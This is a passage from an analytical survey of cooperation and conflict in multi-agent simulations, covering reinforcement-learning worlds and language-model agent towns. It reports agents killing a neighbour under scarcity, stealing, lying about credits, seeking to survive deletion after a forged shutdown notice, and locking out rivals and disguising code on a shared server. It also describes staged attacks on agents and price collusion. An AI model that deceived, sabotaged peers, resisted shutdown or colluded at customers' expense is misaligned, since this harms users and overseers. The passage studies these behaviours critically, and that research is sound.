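| Cleanup | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |

Walls reduced the amount of sharing that agents needed. At a sharing ratio of 0.25, returns more than doubled in the orchard with rooms but barely changed in the open one. In Cleanup, agents that shared fully earned little more than half as much as those with a ratio of 0.5, which is consistent with agents being unable to tell whether their own work helped.

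These figures describe agents playing with the partners they trained with. *SocialJax* has no set of held-out partners like Melting Pot's. Its closest equivalent is a test that mixes agents trained on shared reward with agents trained on their own reward. In the open orchard, a single selfish agent did severe harm by taking the last apple in a patch, while the cooperative agents tended to hold back even more than usual. When the orchard was divided into rooms, severe harm required more than one selfish agent, because a lone one that had emptied its room had to find the entrance to the other.

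The contest's successor uses language-model agents and Concordia, a framework for simulating social situations. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports both promise and limits in these agents' ability to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in new settings. It recommends building agents that adapt to varied social demands instead of brittle rules made for one task, like those that won the Melting Pot contest.

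### Who meets whom

A designer can also decide how many different partners an agent meets. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, placed 32 agents on a network and had each play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a randomly chosen neighbour each time. Every agent had its own Q-network and saw only the opponent's previous action. Son and colleagues generated 100 networks of agents of each of three types and ran each one for 100,000 rounds.

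Defection spread most in dense networks and in networks where few steps separate any two agents. In networks where any two agents are linked with a fixed probability, most runs ended in complete mutual defection once that probability exceeded 0.2. In networks where a few well-connected agents act as hubs, mutual defection occurred in less than about 60% of games when the average path between agents was longer than three links, but often in more than 80% when it was shorter than 2.5.

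Son and colleagues suggest that an agent with many neighbours is more likely to face a different strategy each time, so it can rely less on others returning its cooperation. They compare this to a lower discount factor, which explains the direction of the effect. But with their payoffs, always cooperating is the best reply to tit-for-tat whenever the discount factor is above 0.2, and the agents used 0.99. Having many neighbours would have to act like a very large drop in the discount factor for this effect alone to stop cooperation from being the best reply.

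The third type of network helps separate the two influences because it keeps the average number of neighbours constant but rewires some links at random, which shortens the paths. Mutual defection still rose, probably because a defecting strategy needs fewer rounds to reach everyone. This suggests that small, loosely connected neighbourhoods protect cooperation, though agents in them also meet fewer kinds of partner.

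Son and colleagues then let agents choose their partners from the whole population, with 20 runs per setting. Agents that saw only an opponent's recent actions reached similar levels of mutual cooperation whether they saw one, five or ten. Mutual cooperation fell below 30% when agents saw the opponent's identity and only its last action, but recovered to above 50% when they saw its identity and its last five or ten actions.

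This happens because cooperators have more to learn than defectors. A defector can learn to exploit a single victim, while a cooperator attracts many partners and has to learn separately to retaliate against each one that defects. Identities without records can therefore help exploiters more than their victims. A longer record lets a cooperator learn a general rule, such as defecting against anyone who often defects. The game had no map and the network never changed, so agents couldn't move away from a bad neighbour.

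### Learning to answer a defector

Melting Pot's prosocial agents cooperated and were exploited, while its selfish agents often failed to cooperate. Reciprocal Q-augmentation, described in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026), is meant to avoid both failures. The goal is an agent that learns only from its own reward but still sustains cooperation, resists exploitation and draws a defecting partner into cooperating.

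The agent learns Q(own action, partner's action), its estimate of future reward for each pair of actions. It also learns to predict how its partner will respond to each action it might take. It then evaluates its own Q-function with the roles swapped, which estimates what it would earn in its partner's place:

cooperative value = Q(own action, partner's response) + α × Q(partner's response, own action),

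where α sets the weight of the partner's interests. Replacing the plus sign with a minus gives a defecting value, which favours actions that hurt the partner.

The table shows this calculation for the Prisoner's Dilemma given earlier, with α = 1. For simplicity, it uses single-round payoffs instead of learned long-run values.

| Predicted response | Cooperative value of cooperating | Cooperative value of defecting | Defecting value of cooperating | Defecting value of defecting |
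|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner cooperates | 3 + 3 = 6 | 4 + 0 = 4 | 3 − 3 = 0 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| Partner defects | 0 + 4 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 − 4 = −4 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

An agent that follows the cooperative value cooperates even with a partner it expects to defect. Morri and colleagues found this weakness in practice when they paired an agent that used only the cooperative value with a selfish agent trained by PPO. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the cooperative agent averaged 0.7 and the selfish agent averaged 3.7.

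The full method therefore switches between the two values. At each step, the agent compares its partner's action with what its own cooperative policy would have done in the partner's place, and adds any loss in value to a running total. When the total passes a threshold, the agent plays its defecting policy for a fixed number of steps, then resets the total and cooperates again. In the example above, each defection adds 6 − 4 = 2, so with a threshold of 5, the third defection in a row triggers punishment.

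Morri and colleagues tested this against a PPO partner that was still learning, in three repeated matrix games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt and the Traveler's Dilemma. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gets that number plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2. Each player gains by slightly undercutting the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2. The table gives the pair's combined reward.

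| Game | Two PPO agents | PPO and a switching agent that learns alongside it | PPO and a pre-trained switching agent | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 7.98 | 8.00 | 8 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 14 | 16.8 | 19.3 | 20 |

Morri and colleagues also paired copies of the cooperative version and compared them with pairs trained by six standard algorithms. The new method reached the best total payoff in all three games, even when the two players had different payoffs. QMIX, an algorithm that trains agents on their combined reward, did not reach it in any of them.

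The results were weaker in CleanUp-Lite, a small Cleanup world for two agents that can also knock each other out of play for five rounds. Two PPO agents earned 14 in total, a PPO agent and a switching agent earned 16, and a PPO agent with a partner that always followed the cooperative value earned 18. The totals varied by up to 5 between runs, so this order is uncertain. The switching agent tried to hit its partner about 60,000 times during training, compared with 11,000 attempts between cooperative copies. Its partner cleaned somewhat more, but fighting takes time away from cleaning and picking.

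The method has so far handled only two players. With two, an agent knows who defected and punishes the right player. In an orchard with seven agents, it may not know who defected, and its punishment may hit others. Both players need the same actions and much the same game, because the agent judges its partner's interests by its own. Each player also sees the full state of the world. PPO was the only outside partner, and it had a whole training run to learn that defection brought punishment. Melting Pot's background agents don't learn during a test, so an agent can't teach them to cooperate and has to protect itself.

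### Practice at handling attackers

Making attacks unprofitable removes the experience from which agents learn to defend themselves. Leibo and colleagues note that a population will do well with strangers only if its training explored behaviour similar to the strangers' behaviour. Suppose that guarding a patch loses an agent one apple per episode and saves it 20 apples in an episode with an attacker. Guarding is worthwhile only if attackers appear in more than one episode in 20. As agents learn that attacking is unprofitable, attackers become rarer than that, and agents stop guarding. Barnett and Burden's agents likewise lost most of their tendency to retaliate once they cooperated with each other.

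One remedy is to include some uncooperative agents in training. A team in the Melting Pot contest trained its agents to maximise a shared reward and found that they developed bad habits in Cleanup and the berry-growing world because they had no competitors. Adding scripted players that only collected food improved the agents' performance, but the team thought training without real opponents might still have limited its final result.

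Agents can learn little from opponents that are too strong. In King of the Hill, a team game played with paint guns, exploiters trained directly against skilled background agents did worse than agents whose training opponents improved at the same pace as they did. A designer could therefore introduce weak attackers first and strengthen them as the defenders improve.

Training with attackers can also make agents aggressive. The visitors in the open orchard earned nothing for hitting anyone, but they became quick to fire because they had trained among agents that were rewarded for it. A designer who adds attackers to training would also need to test the agents with peaceful strangers and count how often the agents shoot first.

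## Language-model agents in simulated worlds with theft and violence

The agents in Melting Pot start training with no knowledge of their world and learn from rewards whether to share or shoot. An agent driven by a large language model starts with much more, because its developer has trained the model to predict human writing, which is full of theft, war, trade and friendship, and usually also to follow instructions and avoid harm. In a simulated world, a program describes the agent's surroundings and possible actions in words. The model reasons in writing and names an action, and the program carries it out.

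The model's parameters usually stay fixed during a run, so the agent adapts only through the text it receives, which includes its saved notes, recent events and other agents' messages. In Gathering, scarcity led agents to shoot because shots that brought extra apples changed their networks, but a language-model agent that gains by stealing will steal more only if its reasoning takes the gain into account. It may also steal on its first turn, before it has gained anything, or never steal, however much it would gain. Rewording a rule can change its behaviour even when the rule's effect stays the same.

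### Two agents and no food

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, had eight language models control agents on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. They based the world on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which agents compete for resources. The prompt, the text that a model receives before it acts, set out these rules:

- Moving uses 2 units of energy, while staying still or sending a message uses 1.
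- An agent that steps onto an energy source gains 50 units, and the source disappears.
- Reproducing uses 150 units.
- An agent that runs out of energy dies.
- An agent can give energy to another agent in view, or kill it and take its energy.

The prompt gave the agents no goal and didn't tell them to stay alive. It mentioned no downside or risk to attacking. An agent could move and attack in the same turn, and its memory covered only its last three steps.

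In one experiment, food was available and the population could grow to 60. GPT-4o agents often shared energy and occasionally attacked. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents also attacked. GPT-4.1-mini agents didn't attack, but they shared little and tried to reproduce often.

The scarcity test put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. An agent that stayed still would last about 20 steps, or about 40 if it killed the other first. With no food to compete for and no task to share, an attacker gained only the other agent's energy, and this gain was the same for every model. Masumori and Ikegami then repeated the test with one extra sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

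| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with sharing | Attack, "game" prompt | Sharing, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

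Five of the eight models never attacked, although they stood to gain as much as the others. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per model and prompt, so GPT-4o's 83% would be five trials out of six. A model that attacked half the time would have only a 1 in 64 chance of never attacking in six trials, so the difference between GPT-4o and the peaceful models is probably real. The effect of the extra sentence is less certain, because a gap as large as GPT-4o's, five trials against one, would arise about 8% of the time even if the sentence made no difference.

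Masumori and Ikegami attribute the attacks to extreme scarcity, but other conditions changed too. GPT-4o attacked far more readily in the barren world, which also had two agents instead of dozens, side by side and close to death. To isolate the effect of scarcity, they would have had to vary only the food supply, as Leibo and colleagues did in Gathering.

The term "survival instinct" also covers both avoiding danger and attacking other agents, which didn't go together. In another test, the prompt told agents to fetch a treasure beyond a poison area and warned that entering the area would soon kill them. Claude 3.5 Haiku set out for the treasure in only a third of trials, compared with every trial when the path was safe, yet it never attacked and often gave its energy away. Gemini 2.5 Pro walked into the poison in every trial but attacked its neighbour in half of the scarcity trials. If a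 single survival instinct drove both behaviours, Haiku should have been more likely to attack. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to the human text used to train the models, which would explain why a model might kill to survive but not why these two differ so much.

### Moral types as inherited instructions

In most evolved ecologies, killing spreads if killers leave more offspring. If every agent runs on the same language model, the survivors' offspring have the same parameters as the victims' offspring would have had, so selection can act only on differences in instructions or memories. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, used instructions in this way. They simulated a society of hunter-gatherers in which each agent's prompt assigned it one of four moral types:

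- Selfish agents care only about themselves. They reproduce but don't look after their offspring.
- Kin-focused agents help their relatives and treat everyone else as a means to an end.
- Reciprocal agents help those who show similar concern for others.
- Universal agents help everyone, including selfish agents.

Offspring inherit their parent's type exactly. Agents lose health over time and die when it reaches zero. Gathering plants is safe but restores little health. Hunting restores more, but prey injure hunters who fail. Hunters who work together succeed more often and share the injuries. Newborns start with very little health and usually need food from a parent.

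Agents can also rob or fight each other. Robbing transfers health from the victim to the robber, while fighting only does damage. The chance of success depends on relative physical ability, and stronger attackers gain more. Both actions use slightly more health than peaceful ones. Unlike a failed hunt, a failed attack causes no injury, so the victim has to choose to strike back to hurt the attacker. An agent can therefore rob a weak neighbour with little loss of health, but it may lose a hunting partner.

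Across 20 runs in four settings, the universal and reciprocal types had the most stable outcomes, and selfish agents did badly. Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to cooperation and mutual help. They also report a "self-purging" effect among selfish agents, which suggests that these agents contributed to their own decline. They varied conditions such as whether agents could see one another's moral type and how many rounds of messages they could exchange before acting. The winning type changed with how much effort it took to judge who deserves help, a step universal agents can skip.

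Selfish agents failed partly because of how Zhou and colleagues defined them. They never feed their young, so few of their offspring survive in a world where newborns need feeding. Kin-focused agents are a better comparison because they feed their offspring but don't care about outsiders. The two group-minded types were more stable than the kin-focused agents, which is better evidence that cooperating beyond the family helped. This evidence is still modest, because each setting had five runs if the runs were evenly divided.

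Because the prompts told each agent how to treat others, the experiment shows which instructions survive under a given set of rules, not how the models would behave without such instructions. A designer could use the same method to test a world before using it, by adding a few agents instructed to rob and checking whether their descendants take over.

### Five towns

Emergence AI, a New York company that develops AI agents, did not assign its agents moral types. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town with more than 40 locations and more than 120 tools, or actions an agent can take. Ten agents lived there for 15 days, each with a name, a role such as explorer or conflict mediator, and a lasting memory.

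An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies when its energy reaches zero. Recharging takes credits. Every agent starts with three credits and earns more by presenting its recent work every few days and winning the other agents' votes. Agents can also pay one another or steal. They can propose laws, which pass if 70% of agents vote for them, and they can punish or delete an agent by the same kind of vote.

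Akkil and colleagues ran five copies of the town that differed only in the models driving the agents. Four towns used one model each, and the fifth used all four. The crime counts below cover successful punches, thefts and arson, and come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own report.

| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Course of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 58 proposals, with 98% of votes in favour |
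| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | Crimes still rising on the last day |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | All dead in about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | Agents did too little to stay alive, and all died within seven days |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | Crimes rose steeply, then levelled off |

The towns with less crime did not have better survival. The Gemini town had the most crime and lost no agents, while the GPT-5-mini town had almost no crime and its agents starved. The Grok and Gemini towns both had about 4.6 crimes per starting agent per day, but the Gemini total was higher because its agents lived longer. A designer who ranked the towns by fewest total crimes would place the Grok town well ahead of the Gemini town, even though every agent in the Grok town died.

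Emergence AI reports that crime counts in the mixed town levelled off when seven of its ten agents had died. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the population may have developed restraint, but a simpler explanation is that fewer agents were left to commit crimes.

Emergence AI ran each town several times but published figures from only one run of each, and says the general pattern held across the others. Agents in a town influence one another, so 683 crimes by ten agents count as only one observation of a town. Akkil and colleagues chose the models for their low cost and make no claim about which vendor's models behave best. Newer and larger models have since replaced all of them.

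The company also has a commercial interest in striking stories about agents and in demand for safer ones, because it sells agent systems. Fortune (2026) calls it an enterprise AI startup, and the company ends its report by arguing that autonomous agents need formally verified safety architectures, meaning software that provably blocks forbidden actions. However, it released its prompts and logs, so other researchers can check its account.

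### What the town rewarded

The prompts show what an agent gained from each crime. A theft took all of the victim's credits, up to ten, more than three times an agent's starting balance. The thief then ran home automatically, but the victim and any witnesses knew who had done it. Punching raised an agent's "Influence", one of four needs that the prompt told it to keep high. Burning down a building forced everyone out for four hours and gained the arsonist nothing.

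Akkil and colleagues list 237 violations in the mixed town, broken down by agent and type. The company's report gives 352 crimes for the same town, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Only 24 violations were thefts, which the payoffs explain, since theft was the only crime that brought in the credits agents needed to live. Another 55 were arson, which the payoffs do not explain, and the remaining 158 were violence.

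They don't explain the punches well either. The prompt listed hugging, kissing and flirting alongside punching as ways to gain Influence, and described only punching as criminal, so an agent that wanted Influence could get it peacefully. Removing punching from the list would be a simple ablation. If agents kept punching, they would be acting on something other than the advertised gain.

Some of the encouragement to commit crimes came from the wording of the prompt, roles and tools. The prompt instructed agents to show strong feelings through physical action. The conflict mediator's role called for "physical confrontations", and the intelligence specialist's role included the instruction "Take what you can". Those two agents exchanged the first punches in the Grok town, and about an hour later a third agent stole from one of them. The arson tool's instructions limited its use to cases where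 the model's "character" was driven to destruction, revenge or chaos, which invites role-play. However, agents with the same roles and tools committed no crimes in the Claude town, so the wording alone was not enough to cause crime.

### Retaliation in the mixed town

In the mixed town, two of the three Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations. The two Claude agents committed three violations in 8,168 actions, compared with none in the all-Claude town. Emergence AI presents this as evidence that safe agents can learn unsafe norms from their neighbours.

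Retaliation fits the details better than the adoption of neighbours' norms. One agent, Kade, committed all three violations, and all were against Flora, which had burned down Kade's home and had burned the public library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. By the definition used for Commons Harvest, this looks more like a sanction than an attack, because Kade harmed an agent that had broken the rules and left the others alone. An agent that had absorbed its neighbours' norms would presumably have stolen from harmless agents too. But retaliation can start feuds, so a designer would still want to know about it, and one agent's behaviour in one run is very weak evidence for either explanation.

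Violations fell from 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in the Grok town to 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues credit the influence of less violent neighbours, but the roles assigned to Grok also changed. Two of the three agents in the Grok town's opening fights, Anchor and Flora, ran on Gemini in the mixed town. Shuffling the models among the roles over several runs would separate the two explanations.

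### A town with no crime and many lies

The Claude town had the most proven deception. Agents told others that they had no credits and would shut down unless someone sent one, when the town's ledger showed they had some left. Akkil and colleagues checked suspicious messages against the ledger and confirmed 18 of these false pleas in the Claude town, 7 in the mixed town, 4 in the Grok town and 3 in the Gemini town. The Grok town lasted only about four days, so its daily rate was close to the Claude town's. The Claude town's total also overstates the number of separate lies, since a plea to five agents counts five times, and all the flagged messages there came from about six episodes.

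An agent needs no special tool to make a false plea, and it gains a credit if the plea works. The prompts and tool descriptions called punching, theft and arson crimes, but the town's founding constitution had no article against lying. This is consistent with the Claude agents avoiding the acts that the text labelled as crimes while taking advantage of one it did not.

How much an agent gains by lying depends on how easily others believe it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The other scouts' reports overlapped with the liar's, so a careful listener could detect the lies. When the liar lied most often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while the newer Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Better listeners would make false pleas less useful without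 any new rule in the town.

### The second Emergence World

Emergence AI published a second experiment in September 2026, with larger and newer models. According to Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026), a Hungarian news report, eight towns started from the same state. Seven ran on one model each, among them Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, and the eighth used a mix of them. Agents again got credits by doing work that others voted to reward or by stealing. The program permanently deleted any agent that spent 24 hours with no credits.

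The researchers left the towns alone at first, then staged three attacks. On the fourth day, messages offered free credits to agents that ran attached code. On the tenth, a forged notice from the town hall claimed that human lawmakers were preparing to shut the towns down. On the thirteenth, agents got access to a tool that was openly described as the product of a hack and let them read one another's private diaries.

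Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reported for Bloomberg that agents lied, stole, accepted false information without checking it, and voted to "kill" one of their peers. When they believed that people might end the experiment, they looked for ways to survive deletion. The Grok town died out on the fourth day, as in the first experiment. A Bulgarian news report, *Нова притеснителна симулация*, attributes this to agents running out of energy after failing to cooperate. If so, the town failed because its agents cooperated too little, whether or not they were also violent.

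The extinction happened again with a newer Grok model, which makes it less likely that the first one was a fluke, although the town's rules and roles were much the same both times. The two experiments are hard to compare for the other models because the models and their sizes changed and the staged attacks were new. Any of these could explain a change in an agent's honesty.

In at least one town, agents seem to have developed a warning that no act would go unpunished. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* reports that one agent began repeating the phrase "ledger remembers who" and that agents used it almost 5,000 times, but the article doesn't establish that the phrase reduced theft. A shared record of who did what can make theft less rewarding, because victims and bystanders can respond later. The foragers in the Kempner team's worlds couldn't do this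 because they had no memory.

The share of messages that the researchers couldn't understand reached about 55% in the Gemini town, 50% in the GPT-5.5 town and over 40% in the Claude town. A designer who relies on reading messages to detect planned attacks might therefore miss them, but could still read the record of completed thefts and payments.

### Sabotage on a shared server

Simulated towns with roles and violence are very different from the work that companies give AI agents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested a more realistic conflict. Three copies of the same model had to rewrite the same program, which ran on a shared server, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew the others existed. They had enough control of the server to lock one another out. Each episode lasted four hours.

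The instructions allowed only one agent to succeed, so removing the others helped the attacker, and a surviving rival contributed nothing to the task, much as in Core War. With every model tested, agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code as a rival's.

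Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, far more than the Sugarscape study's scarcity test or the published Emergence towns. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce that all the agents agreed to, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or hadn't ended when time ran out. In successful truces, agents recognised that the others were following conflicting instructions, removed their harmful code and asked a person to decide.

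More capable agents didn't always use less force. Agents running Mythos-class models often locked the others out first and made peace afterwards, and more capable agents can take forceful action more quickly. Some Mythos 5 agents instead proposed a performance contest and agreed to accept the winner's language. In one case, the agent assigned to Rust, a fast programming language, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers still kept the agreement, even though this meant abandoning their own users' instructions. The agreement was like the contracts of Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, but nothing outside the agents enforced it.

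### Harm without an attack

Agents on a shared system can also harm one another without meaning to. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times per second. In one run, 2.4 million requests got only 117 jobs through, or about one in 20,000. As in Commons Harvest, each agent gained by taking more, and together they made the queue nearly useless without attacking one another.

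Copies of one model may be especially prone to such failures because they tend to make the same choice. Anthropic found that agents who could talk to each other in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply lowered their rewards. People would be more likely to choose differently from one another, so their mistakes would be less likely to coincide.

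Agents that get along can also harm others. In a pricing game, three to eight agents sold the same goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched prices exactly by reading a public list. Agreeing on a minimum price is cooperative by the definition used here, since it keeps every seller in business and raises their joint profit, but it does so at customers' expense. El and Zou's simulated sellers, by contrast, harmed their audiences by competing. Rewarding agents only for getting along would also reward price-fixing.

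*Worse Together* (2026) compared separate agents, each serving its own user, with a single coordinating agent that served everybody. Across four environments, separate agents often did worse, though the size and direction of the gap depended on the model and the environment. Agents gradually took part less, left work unfinished, or failed to get their users' requests across to others. An unresponsive agent can harm a group as much as one that attacks it, as in the GPT-5-mini town, which starved with only two crimes on record.

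Putting one agent in charge of the team, or adding guidance to the prompts, could recover the lost performance in controlled settings. *Worse Together* warns that shared workspaces may have neither a lead agent nor such guidance. It proposes training agents to consider the welfare of other agents and their users, which would change the model instead of its environment. Anthropic also calls for environments that put social pressure on agents, which would train models through their environments.

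### Separating the model from the world

None of these experiments shows how much of the behaviour came from the model and how much from the world. The model does matter, because the scarcity test, the first Emergence World and Anthropic's server conflict each kept the world fixed and changed the model, and all found large differences in behaviour.

Fewer comparisons hold the model fixed and change the world, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 appears in two of the settings. Ten copies of it lived in a town for 15 days without committing a crime, while three copies on a shared server usually fought until one side won or time ran out. The difference in conduct must have depended on the setting, but the settings differed in many ways. The agents on the server had incompatible instructions, their prompts did not describe sabotage as a crime, and they had no vote to settle disputes. Any of these could explain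 the change.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that had to divide themselves between choices, with up to eight jobs to complete. In one condition, all nine agents in a group saw the same number in their prompts, and in another, each saw a different number. Both conditions used the same set of prompts and differed only in which agents were grouped together. Groups running a model called Sol completed 7.25 jobs on average with different numbers and 5.12 with a shared one. Gemini groups completed 7.25 and 5.50, respectively. A third model, Haiku, made the same choice in every condition.

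Sol agents chose the main option almost equally often with different numbers (158 times out of 216) and with a shared one (160 times), but different numbers spread their choices better within each group. Changing the world helped Sol and Gemini but not Haiku, which suggests there may be no general answer to whether the model or the world matters more.

The same method would work for theft and violence. A researcher could take Emergence World, whose prompts are public, and run every combination of several models and several sets of rules. The researcher could, for example, compare the normal theft rule with one that returns stolen credits to the victim after an hour, and count thefts per agent per day.

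| | Theft pays | Stolen credits go back |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Model B | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Model C | 0 | 0 |

Model A steals mainly when it gains from theft, so a designer can stop most of its thefts with the rule. Model B steals almost as much when it gains nothing, so its thefts come from the model or from the wording of the prompt. Model C doesn't steal in either world. It might still steal if a thief could take more, which the researcher could test.

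Because these agents respond to descriptions, the researcher should also vary the prompt independently of the world's actual rules. In one version, the prompt would promise ten credits per theft, but the thief would get none. The agents' behavior on the first day, when they had only read the promise, would show their initial inclination. If thefts then declined, the agents would be learning from experience within the run. In a second version, the payoff would stay the same but the prompt would omit the word "illegal", to test how much peaceful agents rely on that label. In a third, the prompt would call the town a game, the change that may have reduced GPT-4o's attacks in the scarcity test.

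Each combination would need several separate towns, because agents in the same town affect one another. Three models, two payoffs and two labels make 12 combinations, so ten towns for each would take 120 runs. The runs could be shorter than 15 days, since the crime counts in the Emergence towns diverged clearly within the first week. The researcher would also need to rotate the models through the ten roles in any mixed town. Otherwise a difference between roles could look like a difference between models, for example if one model played a violent resource strategist and another played a peaceful community anchor.

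## Proposals to train AI systems in cooperative worlds

The language models in Emergence World had finished training before they entered the towns, and their parameters did not change there. Some people who work on AI safety would instead train AI systems inside a shared world where cooperation benefits them, hoping the systems will still behave well when they later deal with people. This would be a method of alignment, which means getting AI systems to act on goals that people would endorse. Part of its appeal is that nobody would have to write those goals down in full.

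### Food that takes several agents to get

*Half-baked alignment idea*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sketches a world where learning agents of widely different intelligence live together and have to eat to earn reward. Its author, who admits not having thought the idea through, would choose rules that reward tit-for-tat with a strong bias towards cooperation.

| Rule | Reason for it |
|---|---|
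| Getting food takes several agents, for instance through a vote or by pooling tokens that each agent receives at a fixed rate | A living neighbour becomes useful |
| There is more than enough food, and agents can't steal food or tokens | An attacker seizes nothing and has no competition to remove |
| Almost every agent can expect to meet one much smarter than itself | A clever agent has reason to treat weaker ones as it would want a smarter one to treat it |
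| Weak agents can band together and defeat a strong one | Attacking is risky even for the strongest agent |

These rules affect all four parts of an attack's payoff. They also need something other than hunger to limit the population, and the author suggests predators, disease and harsh conditions.

Requiring several agents to cooperate for a meal doesn't make every agent valuable to the others. Suppose five agents have to pool their tokens for a meal that feeds five. In a group of ten, one agent could kill five others and the five survivors would eat just as well, though one more death would starve the rest. To protect everyone, a designer would have to keep groups close to the minimum size or make food per agent rise with group size, which might happen if only a large group could bring down big game.

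The plan would train agents of different intelligence levels together. An agent would sometimes be the smartest one present until a smarter one arrived and treated it based on how it had treated the weaker ones. Agents might also live several lives without knowing how intelligent they would be in the next.

The author would train only part of an AI system in this world, a "conscience" that would then stay fixed and set goals for a "brain", such as a language model, that could keep learning. Learning agents can acquire the strategy the author wants. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) built agents that start by cooperating, try to avoid being exploited, and try to return to cooperation after it breaks down. Nobody in the discussion under the post reports having built the proposed world.

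### Organic alignment

Softmax, a research lab that Emmett Shear co-founded, is building worlds with a similar aim. *Align to flourish*, its mission statement, defines organic alignment as what happens when individuals who depend on one another come to share the goal of their whole group's flourishing. The model for this is the body, where liver cells and muscle cells do different things but both keep the organism alive.

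Softmax contrasts this with hierarchical alignment, in which AI systems obey a person or a set of rules. That works until the person or the rules are wrong, which Softmax argues becomes more likely as the subordinate gets smarter. Agents that align themselves with a group should get better at it as they become more intelligent. The Gathering experiments give reason to doubt this, because agents with larger networks attacked more. Whether intelligence helps cooperation depends on whether agents in a given world gain more by using it to cooperate or to attack.

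Softmax plans to begin with small groups of learning agents in simple games. A group that learns to act as one would become a single larger agent, and several of these would form the next training environment. Softmax would repeat this cycle until the agents could enter organic alignment with people. Its mission statement describes a research programme and reports no results.

### Cogs vs Clips

Softmax's first test was a game called Cogs vs Clips, described in *The Alignment League Benchmark*. In the original version, agents called Cogs lived on an asteroid, where they gathered resources, managed their energy and worked assembly machines together to make items called hearts. A swarm called the Clips took over their facilities. The Cogs could communicate only by moving and by showing symbols such as a heart, so they had to infer what their teammates intended. They were scored as a team.

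A later version replaced production with a contest for territory. According to Softmax's *CoGames*, the guide to the software, agents pick up equipment that gives them one of four roles:

- Miners gather resources and deposit them at junctions the team holds.
- Aligners capture neutral junctions, at a price of one heart and one unit of influence each.
- Scramblers disrupt junctions held by the Clips, at a price of one heart each.
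- Scouts are the fourth role.

Agents earn reward at every step in proportion to the territory they control. Miners can't capture junctions, Aligners run out of resources without Miners, and neither can advance through enemy territory until Scramblers clear it. An agent that lost its teammates would soon stop earning reward, so living partners are very valuable to it.

Softmax scored each submitted policy by its value over a replacement. If teams drawn from a pool of other policies average 100 points, and teams that include the new policy average 112, the new policy scores 12. A negative score means teams do better without it. Because the teammates come from other entrants, this also tests how well an agent works with unfamiliar agents, as Melting Pot does.

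The score measures how useful an agent is to a team whose members share the same reward. Because the shared reward removes the temptation to betray teammates, the score doesn't measure what an agent would do if it could benefit from betraying them. The Cogs also cooperate to fight a war against an automated enemy, much as the evolved starlings cooperated to drive out intruders.

A later edition of Softmax's *CoGames* describes tournaments that eliminate weaker policies and teams in stages, still with only one game. In May 2026 Softmax replaced the software with a platform called Coworld, according to the notice *cogames* (2026). People now build games there and enter their own AI agents in ranked leagues. Softmax promises that the cooperation and negotiation skills agents gain will carry over to the real world, but its announcement cites no test of this.

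Crewrift, the game that Softmax uses as the example throughout its documentation, is also much less peaceful. In Softmax's guide, two of the eight players are imposters, who kill crewmates, hide among the rest and try to survive votes to expel them. Such a game gives crewmates practice at detecting deception and imposters practice at deceiving. Language models trained for longer on similar hidden-role games became more inclined to make accusations that nobody could disprove.

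### Red button, blue button

Softmax's fullest case for training on social problems appears in *Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026), an essay about an online poll. It discusses a choice that everyone in a population makes at once. If more than half press blue, everybody lives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red live.

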